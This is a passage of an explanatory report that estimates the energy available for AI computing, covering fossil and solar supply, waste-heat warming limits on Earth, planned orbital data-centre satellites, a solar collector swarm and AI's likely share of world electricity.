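1. Fossil fuels supplied 86.2% of 600.3 exajoules, or 517 exajoules.
2. Fossil power stations generated about 18,200 TWh. This is the world total minus renewables and the 2,812 TWh of nuclear power reported in Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*. It equals 66 exajoules of electricity, which at 38% efficiency took about 172 exajoules of fuel.
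3. The other 345 exajoules went to heat, transport and industry.
4. At 38%, those 345 exajoules would become 131 exajoules of electricity, an average of 4.2 TW.
5. Adding the present 3.6 TW gives 7.8 TW, or about 7.3 TW after grid losses.

So 19 TW of primary energy could yield about 7.3 TW of delivered electricity, a little over twice what users get now. Dividing 19 TW by Gurses's average of 2.3 units of primary energy per unit of electricity would give 8.3 TW. That is too high for this purpose, because the average includes wind, solar and hydroelectric power, and electricity from fossil fuel alone takes about 2.8 units. At 1e12 FLOP/J the corrected supply would support 7.3e24 FLOP/s instead of 8.3e24. (The 9e24 for a world that spends all its energy on computing comes from Sharma's rounder figure of 20 TW, divided by 2.3.)

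The total would rise to about 8.5 TW if power stations converted 50% of the energy in the additional fuel to electricity, an efficiency the best gas plants already exceed. But some of the 345 exajoules is oil and gas that industry makes into plastics, fertilizer and asphalt rather than burning.

The calculation also counts the energy now used for cars and heating as available for AI. Switching to electric cars wouldn't free much fuel for AI if the electricity still came from burning fuel. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, according to the Energy Institute's review, but a fossil power station delivers only about 36% of its fuel's energy to the customer. Burning the petrol in a power station to charge electric cars might therefore save as little as 6% of the fuel. The savings become large only when the electricity comes from wind, solar or hydroelectric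 power instead.

### The tiers in watts

The table gives average power for every tier except the single site, which is listed by capacity. The multiples use the IEA's figure of 55 GW for 2025 as the baseline, and using 90 GW instead would lower them by almost 40%. The last row compares primary energy with electricity. Its multiple would be about 150 if both were measured on the same basis.

| Tier | Date | Power (W) | Multiple of 2025 data-center power |
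|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data center, including cooling | November 2026 | 1.2e9 | 0.02 |
| All data centers | 2025 | 5.5e10 | 1 |
| EU electricity | 2025 | 3.2e11 | 6 |
| US electricity | 2025 | 5.2e11 | 9 |
| Chinese electricity | 2025 | 1.2e12 | 21 |
| World electricity, before grid losses | 2025 | 3.6e12 | 66 |
| World electricity if power stations burned all fossil fuel, after grid losses | 2025 fuel supply | 7.3e12 | 130 |
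| World primary energy | 2025 | 1.9e13 | 340 |

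## Limits set by sunlight and waste heat on Earth

Sunlight brings the Earth about 9,000 times as much power as people use, so it could run far more computing than today's power stations can. Fusion could supply even more. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and enough heat from fusion, or from any source other than the sunlight already arriving, would make the Earth too hot to live on. Estimates of this limit range from about 1.6e15 watts, 80 times present energy use, to more than 4e17 watts.

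### From sunlight to electricity

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, which has an area of about 1.27e14 square metres, so the total intercepted is 1.7e17 watts. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, this is 340 watts per square metre.

Clouds and air reflect almost a quarter of this light and absorb about the same amount, so a little over half reaches the ground. Present solar cells convert about 20% of sunlight into electricity, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. The last column of the table compares each step with the 19 TW of primary energy that people use now.

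| Step | Calculation | Power (W) | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1,360 W/m² × 1.27e14 m² | 1.7e17 | 9,100 |
| Sunlight that reaches the ground or sea | × 0.54 | 9.4e16 | 4,900 |
| Sunlight that reaches land | × 0.29 | 2.7e16 | 1,400 |
| Electricity from panels on all land | × 0.2 | 5.4e15 | 290 |
| Electricity from panels on a tenth of the land | × 0.1 | 5.4e14 | 29 |

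A tenth of Earth's land is about 15 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Russia. Solar panels covering that area would generate about 150 times as much electricity as the world does today, before losses from storage, transmission and the gaps between panels.

Better solar cells would increase power output by a factor of two or three. The best laboratory cells convert nearly 40% of ordinary sunlight, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a limit of about 70% for any solar device. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that even capturing all the sunlight the Earth intercepts would take a civilization only to 1.12 on the Kardashev index.

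### What a 3,000-fold increase would take

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times. Multiplying 19 TW of primary energy by 3,000 gives 5.7e16 watts, twice all the sunlight that reaches land. Collecting that much would require covering all land and sea with panels of about 60% efficiency. The estimate most likely comes from a simpler calculation, in which intercepted sunlight is about 9,000 times present energy use and panels convert a third of it. That calculation does not subtract the light that clouds and air reflect or absorb.

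The 3,000-fold increase is easier to reach if it starts from the world's electricity supply, as it does in Forethought's estimate. Multiplying 3.6 TW by 3,000 gives 1.1e16 watts, which solar panels of 40% efficiency could supply if they covered all the land on Earth. That would leave no land for farms or forests unless some of the panels went to sea, where they would cost more. Forethought thinks AI's share of electricity could rise to between 10% and 30%, which would give AI 1e15 to 3e15 watts.

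### Why waste heat is a separate limit

A computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets warmer. Balbi and Lingam write the balance for an average square metre as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the 1,360 watts per square metre of sunlight and A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. These make the first term 238 watts per square metre. Q is the heat from people's energy use. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which returns part of the radiated heat to the ground. Solving for the warming gives

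ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 kelvin (15°C) is the Earth's average temperature. For small Q this comes to about 0.3°C of warming for each watt per square metre.

Waste heat from present energy use adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put the heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible part of global warming today.

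Burning fuel, splitting uranium and fusing hydrogen all add heat to the Earth, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Satellites that beam power to the ground also add heat, since they collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly move heat that would have arrived anyway. The ground under a panel gets less heat, and the data center that uses the electricity releases the difference elsewhere. Wind and hydroelectric power also draw on energy that sunlight has already delivered.

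Power stations also release waste heat. A nuclear plant at Gurses's 33% efficiency releases three joules of heat for every joule of electricity, counting the heat from the computer that uses it. If the Earth could tolerate 1.6e15 watts of extra heat, such plants could deliver about 5e14 watts of electricity. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would probably have a similar loss.

### The fuel for fusion

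Heat would stop fusion from growing long before fuel did. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate the Earth's stock of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn:

1. A cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium, or 16.4 moles.
2. The oceans hold about 1.386e18 cubic metres of water, and so 2.27e19 moles of deuterium.
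3. Each mole releases 6.94e11 joules if the reactor also burns the tritium and helium-3 that form along the way.
4. The whole stock is therefore worth about 1.6e31 joules.

Leaving the helium-3 unburned would lower the total by about 30%. At 1e16 watts of heat, the Type I threshold, the full stock would last 50 million years. The same paper's total for coal, oil, natural gas and uranium is 6.4e23 joules, enough for two years at that rate. Of the energy sources that add heat to the Earth, probably only fusion and power from space could sustain that rate for long.

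Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when exponential growth would use up the deuterium. If energy use grew 15% a year, it would reach about 7e22 watts by the time the deuterium ran out. That is more than 100,000 times the level at which they expect the Earth's surface to reach the boiling point of water, so humans would not survive long enough to burn most of the fuel.

### How much heat is too much

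One common choice is to allow waste heat equal to 1% of the Earth's heat budget, meaning the sunlight it intercepts. *GATE* includes heating from computation among its constraints, and its cap on compute rests on this 1%. The Earth intercepts about 5.5e24 joules of sunlight a year, so 1% is roughly 5e22 joules:

5e22 J ÷ 3.16e7 seconds in a year = 1.6e15 W

1.6e15 W ÷ 5.1e14 m² of surface = 3.1 W/m²

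That is a little more than the present heating from greenhouse gases. Climate scientists measure such effects as forcing, the change in the Earth's heat balance in watts per square metre. They estimate that doubling carbon dioxide causes a forcing of just under 4. Using 1% of the heat budget would be somewhat like adding 80% of that forcing on top of any greenhouse warming that had already happened.

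Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.9°C of warming at the 1% limit, which is almost certainly too low. The formula keeps the atmosphere constant, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Scaling from the usual central estimate of about 3°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide gives 2.4°C. Balbi and Lingam also regard their figures as underestimates. In their comparison for the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36°C and climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

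The 1% limit is a judgement about how much warming is acceptable, not a physical threshold. Someone willing to accept 5°C of warming could double it, while someone who thinks the climate is already too warm might set it at zero.

A Type I civilization uses 1e16 watts, or 20 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which is about the same forcing as five doublings of carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 5.8°C of warming, and scaling from the carbon dioxide estimate gives about 15°C. The actual warming could be greater, because neither method is reliable so far from the present climate. Reaching Type I with fusion or with power beamed down from satellites would overheat the planet.

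Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds, 6°C and about 42°C. Ecological simulations suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At about 42°C, Earth would enter a moist greenhouse state, in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its oceans to space. Earlier researchers had set the limit at 12°C, the point at which heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Balbi and Lingam think 12°C may be too high, because it doesn't account for how species depend on one another.

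Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, base the limit on the runaway greenhouse instead, in which warming evaporates water and the vapour causes further warming until the planet is far too hot for life. In the climate models they cite, the runaway starts when sunlight increases by 10% to 21%. If waste heat is treated as extra sunlight, the runaway would start at 24 to 50 watts of waste heat per square metre.

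Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), sets the limit at a surface temperature of 100°C. He adds exponentially growing waste heat to absorbed sunlight, calculates the temperature at which the Earth would radiate the total, and adds a fixed 33°C for the greenhouse effect. With energy use growing 2.3% a year, he finds that the surface would reach the limit in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this to illustrate the absurdity of extending past growth far into the future. He doesn't expect the economy to get big enough for waste heat to become a real concern.

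Nachtrieb and Smith also use 100°C, which they call the "Kelvin Limit", but get a higher power limit. Their result fits a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18°C), the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin would cut their limit roughly in half, to 2.2e17 watts.

The table converts each criterion into power, using Balbi and Lingam's formula for the rows that give 6, 12 and 42°C of warming.

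| Criterion | Waste heat (W/m²) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of intercepted sunlight | 3.1 | 1.6e15 |
| Type I civilization, for comparison | 20 | 1.0e16 |
| 6°C of warming (Balbi and Lingam) | 20 | 1.0e16 |
| Runaway greenhouse, lowest estimate (Abbot and Malani) | 24 | 1.2e16 |
| 12°C of warming (earlier work on heat stress) | 42 | 2.2e16 |
| Runaway greenhouse, highest estimate (Abbot and Malani) | 50 | 2.6e16 |
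| 42°C of warming (Balbi and Lingam) | 170 | 8.8e16 |
| Surface at 100°C (Murphy) | 520 | 2.6e17 |
| Surface at 100°C (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 850 | 4.3e17 |

The rows above 50 watts per square metre are not usable as limits, because every climate model that Abbot and Malani cite predicts runaway warming by that point. Boiling point is also a poor criterion because people and crops would die long before the surface reached it. Using it reverses the order of Earth's two limits: Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that civilization would use all the sunlight Earth intercepts before heat became a problem, but under any criterion that keeps the planet habitable, the heat limit for non-solar energy is well below the total intercepted sunlight.

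The choice of criterion affects the power limit much more than the time until growing energy use reaches it. Abbot and Malani find that replacing Murphy's boiling point with the runaway greenhouse shortens that time from about 400 years to about 300, and they take this as confirmation that his method gives the right order of magnitude. The same change lowers the permitted power by a factor of 10 to 20, which lowers an upper bound on compute by the same factor.

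(Balbi and Lingam also give a maximum of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev index, which would be 3e14 to 1e15 watts. Their own formula gives less than 1°C of warming at that level, so the maximum is probably the result of a slip in units.)

### How much heat solar panels add

A panel warms the Earth only if it reflects less light than the surface it covers. For each watt of electricity, the extra heat in watts is

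(reflectivity of the surface − reflectivity of the panel) ÷ panel efficiency

Balbi and Lingam consider perfectly black panels with 100% efficiency on a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight, which gives 0.3 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity. Covering the whole planet with these panels would add about 100 watts per square metre and warm it by 27°C, according to their formula. But 30% is the Earth's albedo as seen from space, and most of it comes from clouds and air, which panels underneath can't change. The surface reflects only about 12% of the light that reaches it.

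Real panels are also far from 100% efficient, which makes the heating worse where the ground is bright. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of sunlight and converts 20% to electricity. On ground of average brightness, it adds 0.1 watts of heat per watt of electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 35%, it adds 1.25 watts, which is still less than half of what a nuclear plant adds. Open water is darker than the panel, so a panel there would cool the Earth slightly.

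A Type I civilization on solar power might therefore heat the Earth by only about 2 watts per square metre, if its panels covered typical surfaces. At 20% efficiency, the panels would have to cover about half the Earth. The estimate depends on a small difference between two uncertain reflectivities, and it leaves out the panels' effects on winds, rainfall and marine life. Still, sunlight is the only source in this comparison that could supply 1e16 watts on Earth without obviously overheating it.

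### Ways around the heat limit

Moving computers off the planet avoids the problem most completely. A computer in orbit can radiate its heat into space and send down only data. Beaming power from satellites to computers on the ground would not help, because that power would still become heat on Earth. Abbot and Malani point out that Murphy's argument wouldn't apply to a civilization that had spread beyond the Earth, and that moving industry to space might be enough even if people stayed at home. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) find that if the Earth's economy grew at 2% a year, heat would cap it within a few centuries, even with fusion, unless output could grow largely without more energy. Growth beyond the cap would have to happen in space. Nachtrieb and Smith also see solar collection in space as the next step, though Smith works for the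 rocket company Blue Origin and so has an interest in that conclusion.

People could also offset waste heat by reducing the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the upper atmosphere, shades in space, and moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Absorbed sunlight would have to fall by about 1.3% to offset the waste heat at the 1% limit, and by about 8% to offset that of a Type I civilization. Abbot and Malani dismiss the idea because even blocking all sunlight would barely delay the limit under exponential growth. At 2.3% growth a year, the delay in reaching Murphy's boiling point works out to about 17 years.

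That objection is sound for growth that never stops, but much weaker for a civilization that holds its energy use at a fixed level. For such a civilization, an 8% shade could keep the planet habitable when it otherwise would not be. The shade would also reduce the light for crops and solar panels, and someone would have to maintain it for as long as the power stations ran. If it were made of particles in the upper atmosphere, they would need regular replacement because they fall out within a few years.

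More efficient chips increase the computation each watt provides, but they don't raise the number of watts the Earth can tolerate. Murphy argues that efficiency gains can't sustain growth for long, because most machines are already close to their limits. Electric motors are 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the maximum efficiency for white light. Computing has much more room to improve, since Ho and colleagues think a roughly 200-fold gain is possible for CMOS. That gain would increase total compute as much as raising the heat limit from 1.6e15 to 3.2e17 watts. By Murphy's calculation, 3.2e17 watts is more than enough to boil the planet.

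Whether such gains would reduce the heat depends on how people use them. In Abbot and Malani's data, energy use grew about 2% a year from 1965 to 2020, even though the output from each unit of energy rose 1.2% a year, because population and incomes grew faster. If cheaper computation leads AI companies to run more of it, power use could keep rising until heat or some other limit stops it. In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) add damage from waste heat to a model of economic growth and find that growth continues in the long run only if people do something about the heat.

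## Power for computing in space

A computer in orbit needs no grid and largely avoids the waste-heat limit. The Sun emits 3.8e26 watts, about 2 billion times what the Earth intercepts. Plans as of 2026 would use very little of it. The largest, from SpaceX, would provide about 120 GW of computing if completed, roughly twice the average power used by all data centers in 2025.

### Plans and test flights in late 2026

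On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's application to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. The company will lose the licence unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*. In approving the plan, the FCC declined to judge whether it will work, as Hindustan Times' *The out-of-this-world plan to run AI from orbit* reports.

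The first design, AI1, would run 120 kilowatts (kW) of computing on average and 150 kW at peak, and would provide 70 kW per ton of satellite (about 14 kg per kilowatt), according to SpaceX's *Starmind* web page. A million of these satellites would use 120 GW, or 3% of the world's present electricity. Free Press Journal gives higher figures of 175 kW on average and 250 kW at peak. That peak exceeds the solar array's 210 kW, so batteries would have to supply the difference.

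In the longer term, SpaceX aims to launch 100 GW of computing a year, which it expects to weigh about a million tonnes. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so the total in orbit would level off at about 500 GW, close to average US electricity generation. Reaching that total would take more than 4 million satellites at 120 kW each, so the goal requires either much larger satellites or a licence for more of them.

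SpaceX's first satellites will carry a version of NVIDIA's 72-chip Rubin system for data centers on the ground. SpaceX expects later ones to use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, its chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) notes that hardened chips are several generations behind ordinary ones and rules them out for affordable AI computing. Unless Terafab closed that gap, its chips would do less computation per joule than ordinary ones.

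Nobody has yet run anything close to a data center in orbit. The start-up Starcloud operated one AI chip on a satellite in late 2025. Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026, with four of its own AI chips and about 1 kW of solar power. The satellite can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to test laser links between two satellites in 2027. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-center satellites. It was still waiting for approval in November.

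### How much sunlight low orbit offers

Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits follow the line between day and night, so they are almost always in sunlight. Google estimates that a panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan*. This is about right, because sunlight in orbit carries 1,360 watts per square metre, while an average square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 180 watts after allowing for night, clouds and air.

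Low orbit also limits solar power, but the limit is very high. The FCC's approval covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Seen from the Sun, dawn-dusk orbits at those altitudes form a ring around the Earth with an area of about 2.2e13 square metres, which receives 3e16 watts. Filling the ring with 30%-efficient panels would generate 9e15 watts, nearly enough for a Type I civilization. Collisions would prevent panels from filling more than a tiny part of it, but even 0.1% would generate more than twice the world's present electricity.

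### Getting rid of the heat

With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only by radiation:

heat radiated (W) = A × ε × F × σT⁴

A is the radiating surface in square metres, and ε is its emissivity, which measures how well it radiates compared with a perfect black surface. F is the share of its view that is open to cold space, σ is 5.67e-8, and T is the temperature in kelvin. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses 0.9 for ε and 0.85 for F. With those values, a 1 GW data center with radiators at 350 kelvin (77°C) needs 1.5 square kilometres of radiating surface:

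1. A perfect radiator at 350 kelvin emits 5.67e-8 × 350⁴ = 851 watts per square metre.
2. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.85 leaves 651 watts.
3. 1e9 W ÷ 651 W/m² = 1.5e6 m².

Turyshev's full calculation gives a radiator area of 2.5 square kilometres, because it also counts the heat that radiators absorb from the Sun and Earth and the heat from pumps and other equipment. Flat panels that radiate from both faces could be about half as large.

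SpaceX's numbers are consistent with the formula, although the astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that there are "basic physical limits" to shedding this much heat. Hindustan Times points out that the International Space Station's radiators handle only 70 kW, less than one AI1 satellite would produce. According to TechSpot, AI1 would have 110 square metres of radiators. If both faces radiate, the radiators would need to be at about 335 kelvin (62°C) for the average load and 354 kelvin (81°C) for the peak, ignoring absorbed heat. The later design, with 160 square metres for 175 kW, would also need about 335 kelvin. If the published areas already count both faces, the radiators would have to run at about 125°C, which is probably too hot for the chips.

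The main difficulty is weight. Turyshev puts radiators at 2 to 10 kg per square metre, so his 2.5 square kilometres of radiators would weigh 5,000 to 25,000 tonnes. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, expects a gigawatt of satellites to weigh 10,000 tonnes in total. Raising the radiators' absolute temperature by 10% would cut their area by almost a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiators, and hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

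*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes eliminating separate radiators by putting the chips between the solar cells and a radiating back surface. This has a good physical basis, because a solar panel already has to radiate as heat all the energy it absorbs from sunlight, except what leaves as electricity. If chips on the panel use that electricity, the panel radiates the same amount of heat as one with no load. A flat panel facing the Sun and radiating equally well from both sides would settle at about 330 kelvin (58°C), ignoring heat from the Earth. However, chips spread over a large panel need longer data links between them.

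### The cost of a gigawatt

Van Berkel estimates that building a 1 GW data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion, including $12 billion to $20 billion for computing hardware. Energy costs about $0.6 billion a year. Free sunlight would save only $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life, so the case for orbit depends heavily on cheap launches and light satellites.

Launch currently costs $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google thinks orbital AI could become feasible around 2035 if the price falls to about $200/kg. The table covers only launch costs, using SpaceX's claims about mass and Turyshev's independent estimate.

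| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt | 1 GW at $200/kg | 1 GW at $2,900/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's long-term goal | 10 kg | $2 billion | $29 billion |
| AI1, according to SpaceX | 14 kg | $3 billion | $41 billion |
| Turyshev | 34–59 kg | $7–12 billion | $99–171 billion |

Turyshev also calculates the most an operator could pay for satellites that replace ground infrastructure costing $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching a satellite could cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total, before communications and operating costs. At the 14 kg per kilowatt that SpaceX claims for AI1, the limit rises to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. If SpaceX's figure is right, then for orbit to compete, launch prices would have to fall much less than Turyshev's own figures suggest. SpaceX's engineers say that AI1 is simpler than a Starlink internet satellite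 because it doesn't need large antennas, but nobody outside the company can check its mass until one flies.

Launch prices also have to fall first. Google's researchers estimate that this would take 1,800 flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket, if it gets cheaper at the rate earlier SpaceX rockets did. The company might make most of those flights for its internet business, since launching the planned 100,000 next-generation Starlink satellites would take about 1,700 flights, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). By late November, two Starship test flights had put 52 of them in orbit.

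SpaceX also presents orbit as the quickest way to expand computing because electricity on the ground is increasingly hard to find. Turyshev accepts that grid connections and equipment often limit data centers more than the total supply of energy does. But supplying the forecast growth in American data centers' electricity use between 2023 and 2028 would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kW each. Orbit would be faster only if SpaceX could build and launch them more quickly than utilities build power stations and lines.

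### Repair, data links and debris

Nobody will be able to replace a failed chip in orbit. Turyshev assumes that operators replace whole satellites instead, and losing one 100 kW satellite from a 1 GW constellation removes only 0.01% of its capacity. Radiators are more vulnerable, because the chance of avoiding any puncture falls exponentially with their area and time in orbit. AI1's design has shielding and spare pumping loops for this reason.

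Radiation seems manageable for ordinary chips on a five-year mission. Google expects a dose of about 750 rad behind shielding. In its ground tests, the memory of its AI chip began to malfunction at around 2,000 rad, and the chip survived doses up to 15,000 rad. Stray particles can still flip individual bits. The tests suggest that these errors matter little when a model answers questions but more during training, where they can affect the rest of the run.

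Sending text to the ground takes very little bandwidth. By Turyshev's arithmetic, a 1 MW satellite that is busy half the time and exchanges 10 gigabits a second with the ground can transfer about 9 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing. At 0.3 watt-hours per question, one kilowatt-hour is enough to answer about 3,300 ChatGPT questions. Even at 10 kilobytes each, that is 33 megabytes, less than 1% of what the link could carry. Video or large scientific datasets could need far more, and clouds block laser links to the ground. SpaceX plans to pass results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay them down. Light takes about 2 milliseconds to travel 600 kilometres, so the delay is also small.

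Links between satellites are a much bigger problem for training. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites and counts how many links can carry data at once when half the machines send to the other half. The ground network provides at least 4,000 such links. Satellites that connect only to their neighbours provide about 90 in a flat formation and 400 in a cube. In a simulation of GPT-3's training that he cites, communication already took 20% to 50% of the time. He concludes that orbital data centers might be able to run trained models but are unlikely to compete at training the largest ones.

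Google's design puts 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre, because shorter distances allow much faster links. SpaceX's Michael Nicholls has described clusters of about ten satellites sharing about 10 terabits a second of capacity, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. Ten satellites would hold 720 chips, which is plenty for answering questions, but training a leading model takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

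A million satellites would also increase the risk of collisions, and the debris from one collision can cause others. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. SpaceX replies that it will test satellites in low orbits before raising them and steer them back into the atmosphere at the end of their lives. Its existing satellites avoid one another automatically. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres, but four of the six approved groups of orbits lie above that, and SpaceX must submit a final plan before using them.

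Burning up old satellites also leaves aluminium oxide particles in the upper atmosphere. In a simulation Van Berkel describes, particles from 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C and changed the ozone hole. Replacing a million AI1 satellites every five years would burn up about 340,000 tonnes a year, 34 times as much. Launching the replacements would take about 2,900 Starship flights a year at 120 tonnes each, or eight a day. Amazon has suggested that deploying the constellation could take centuries, and SpaceX could miss the 2040 deadline even if it works much faster than that.

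### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

According to the FCC (2026), SpaceX's application calls Starmind the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". A million AI1 satellites would fall short of that level by a factor of about 3e15. Reaching it would mean capturing the Sun's whole output, with collectors all around it. Nachtrieb and Smith describe a swarm of independent satellites, because a solid shell would be unstable and mechanically impossible. They imagine the collectors beaming power to planets, but for AI it would be simpler to put the computers beside the collectors and send only data.

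Mercury is the usual choice of building material, because it is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. A rough calculation shows how far it would go:

1. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2e22 square metres.
2. Half of Mercury's mass is 1.65e23 kg.
3. Spread over the sphere, that gives 3.9 kg per square metre, which is similar to the lighter solar arrays on present spacecraft.

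Dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors would take at least 1.8e30 joules to overcome the planet's gravity, as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes. The builders would start with almost none of the Sun's power, so they would have to use each batch of collectors to run the mines and factories that make the next. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed such a process in *Eternity in Six Hours* and estimated that it could dismantle Mercury in about three decades.

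The estimate depends almost entirely on how quickly the swarm can double. Growing from one square kilometre to full size takes 55 doublings, which would take 32 years at seven months per doubling or 275 years at five years per doubling. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has built a mine and factory that can copy themselves. Automation is a much bigger obstacle than material.

### Operating temperature and computation per joule

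A finished swarm would have to radiate the Sun's entire output from its outer surface, so its temperature would depend on its size. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would be about 630 kelvin (360°C), far too hot for present chips. To stay at 300 kelvin, it would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At that distance, half of Mercury's mass would provide only 0.2 kg per square metre of the swarm's surface.

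A colder swarm could compute more with the same power, because the Landauer limit (the least heat released by erasing a bit) falls in proportion to temperature. The table's figures apply if all 3.8e26 watts go to computing at that limit.

| Temperature | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Bits erased per joule | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 1 | 2.7e20 | 1.0e47 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 3.5e20 | 1.3e47 |
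| 100 K | 15 | 1.0e21 | 4.0e47 |
| 30 K | 172 | 3.5e21 | 1.3e48 |

Running computers ten times colder gives ten times the computation with the same power but needs 10,000 times the radiator area, so a civilization with plenty of material and limited power should run its computers cold. If the radiator area is fixed instead, halving the temperature cuts the power the radiators can shed to a sixteenth. Even with twice the operations per joule, total computation falls to an eighth. A civilization short of material should therefore run its computers as hot as they can stand. In either case, the microwave background, the faint glow that fills space, sets a minimum radiator temperature of 2.7 kelvin.

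Running chips colder doesn't help the satellites planned for this decade. Their chips use vastly more energy than the Landauer limit, mostly to charge wires and transistors, and cooling reduces that energy much less than it reduces the limit. The satellites also have to be light, so their designers want hot radiators, which can be smaller for the same heat output.

### Three estimates for a star-powered computer

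In 1999, Bradbury estimated that a computer surrounding the Sun could perform 1e42 operations per second. The astronomer Jason Wright later calculated about 1e47, according to Gurses. Most of the difference comes from the energy they assumed each operation would take. Bradbury assumed 1e-16 joules, about a sixth of what Gurses gives for switching a logic gate in 2023. Wright used the Landauer limit, which is about 3.8e-21 joules at the temperature of a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, or about 1/26,000 of Bradbury's figure. Bradbury also assumed 1e26 watts of power, while the Sun's full output is 3.8 times higher. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the 1e5 gap between the estimates.

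Sandberg also used the Landauer limit in 1999, but calculated it at the temperature of each computer's radiators. His totals therefore vary with the size of the shell, as in the table above. The top row, for a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, matches Wright's figure.

Wright's total is the better upper bound for computers that erase information, while Bradbury's describes a fairly modest improvement on existing transistors. The 1e47 figure is still generous because it treats all sunlight as usable electricity, and at 30% conversion it would fall to 3e46. Sharma makes the most cautious assumption, that hardware stays at its 2026 efficiency of 1e12 FLOP/J, and gets 3.8e38 FLOP/s from the same star.

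These totals combine the output of computers that would be too far apart to work closely together. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so sending a message to the far side of the swarm and getting a reply would take more than half an hour. The swarm could run an enormous number of separate AI instances, but a computation that needed constant communication would have to stay within a small part of it.

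## What share of energy AI could command

AI-focused data centers used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. Long-run estimates use potential shares of 10%, 30% or even 50%, but most of these figures are guesses. The actual share will depend on how much AI companies can pay for electricity compared with other buyers, and how much voters and governments let them use.

### The shares that authors assume

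Forethought puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and suggests it "could perhaps increase 100X", to between 10% and 30%. Forethought doesn't argue for the hundredfold increase in its main text, and it deliberately sets human constraints aside. Reaching 10% to 30% from the 2025 level would take a 20- to 60-fold increase.

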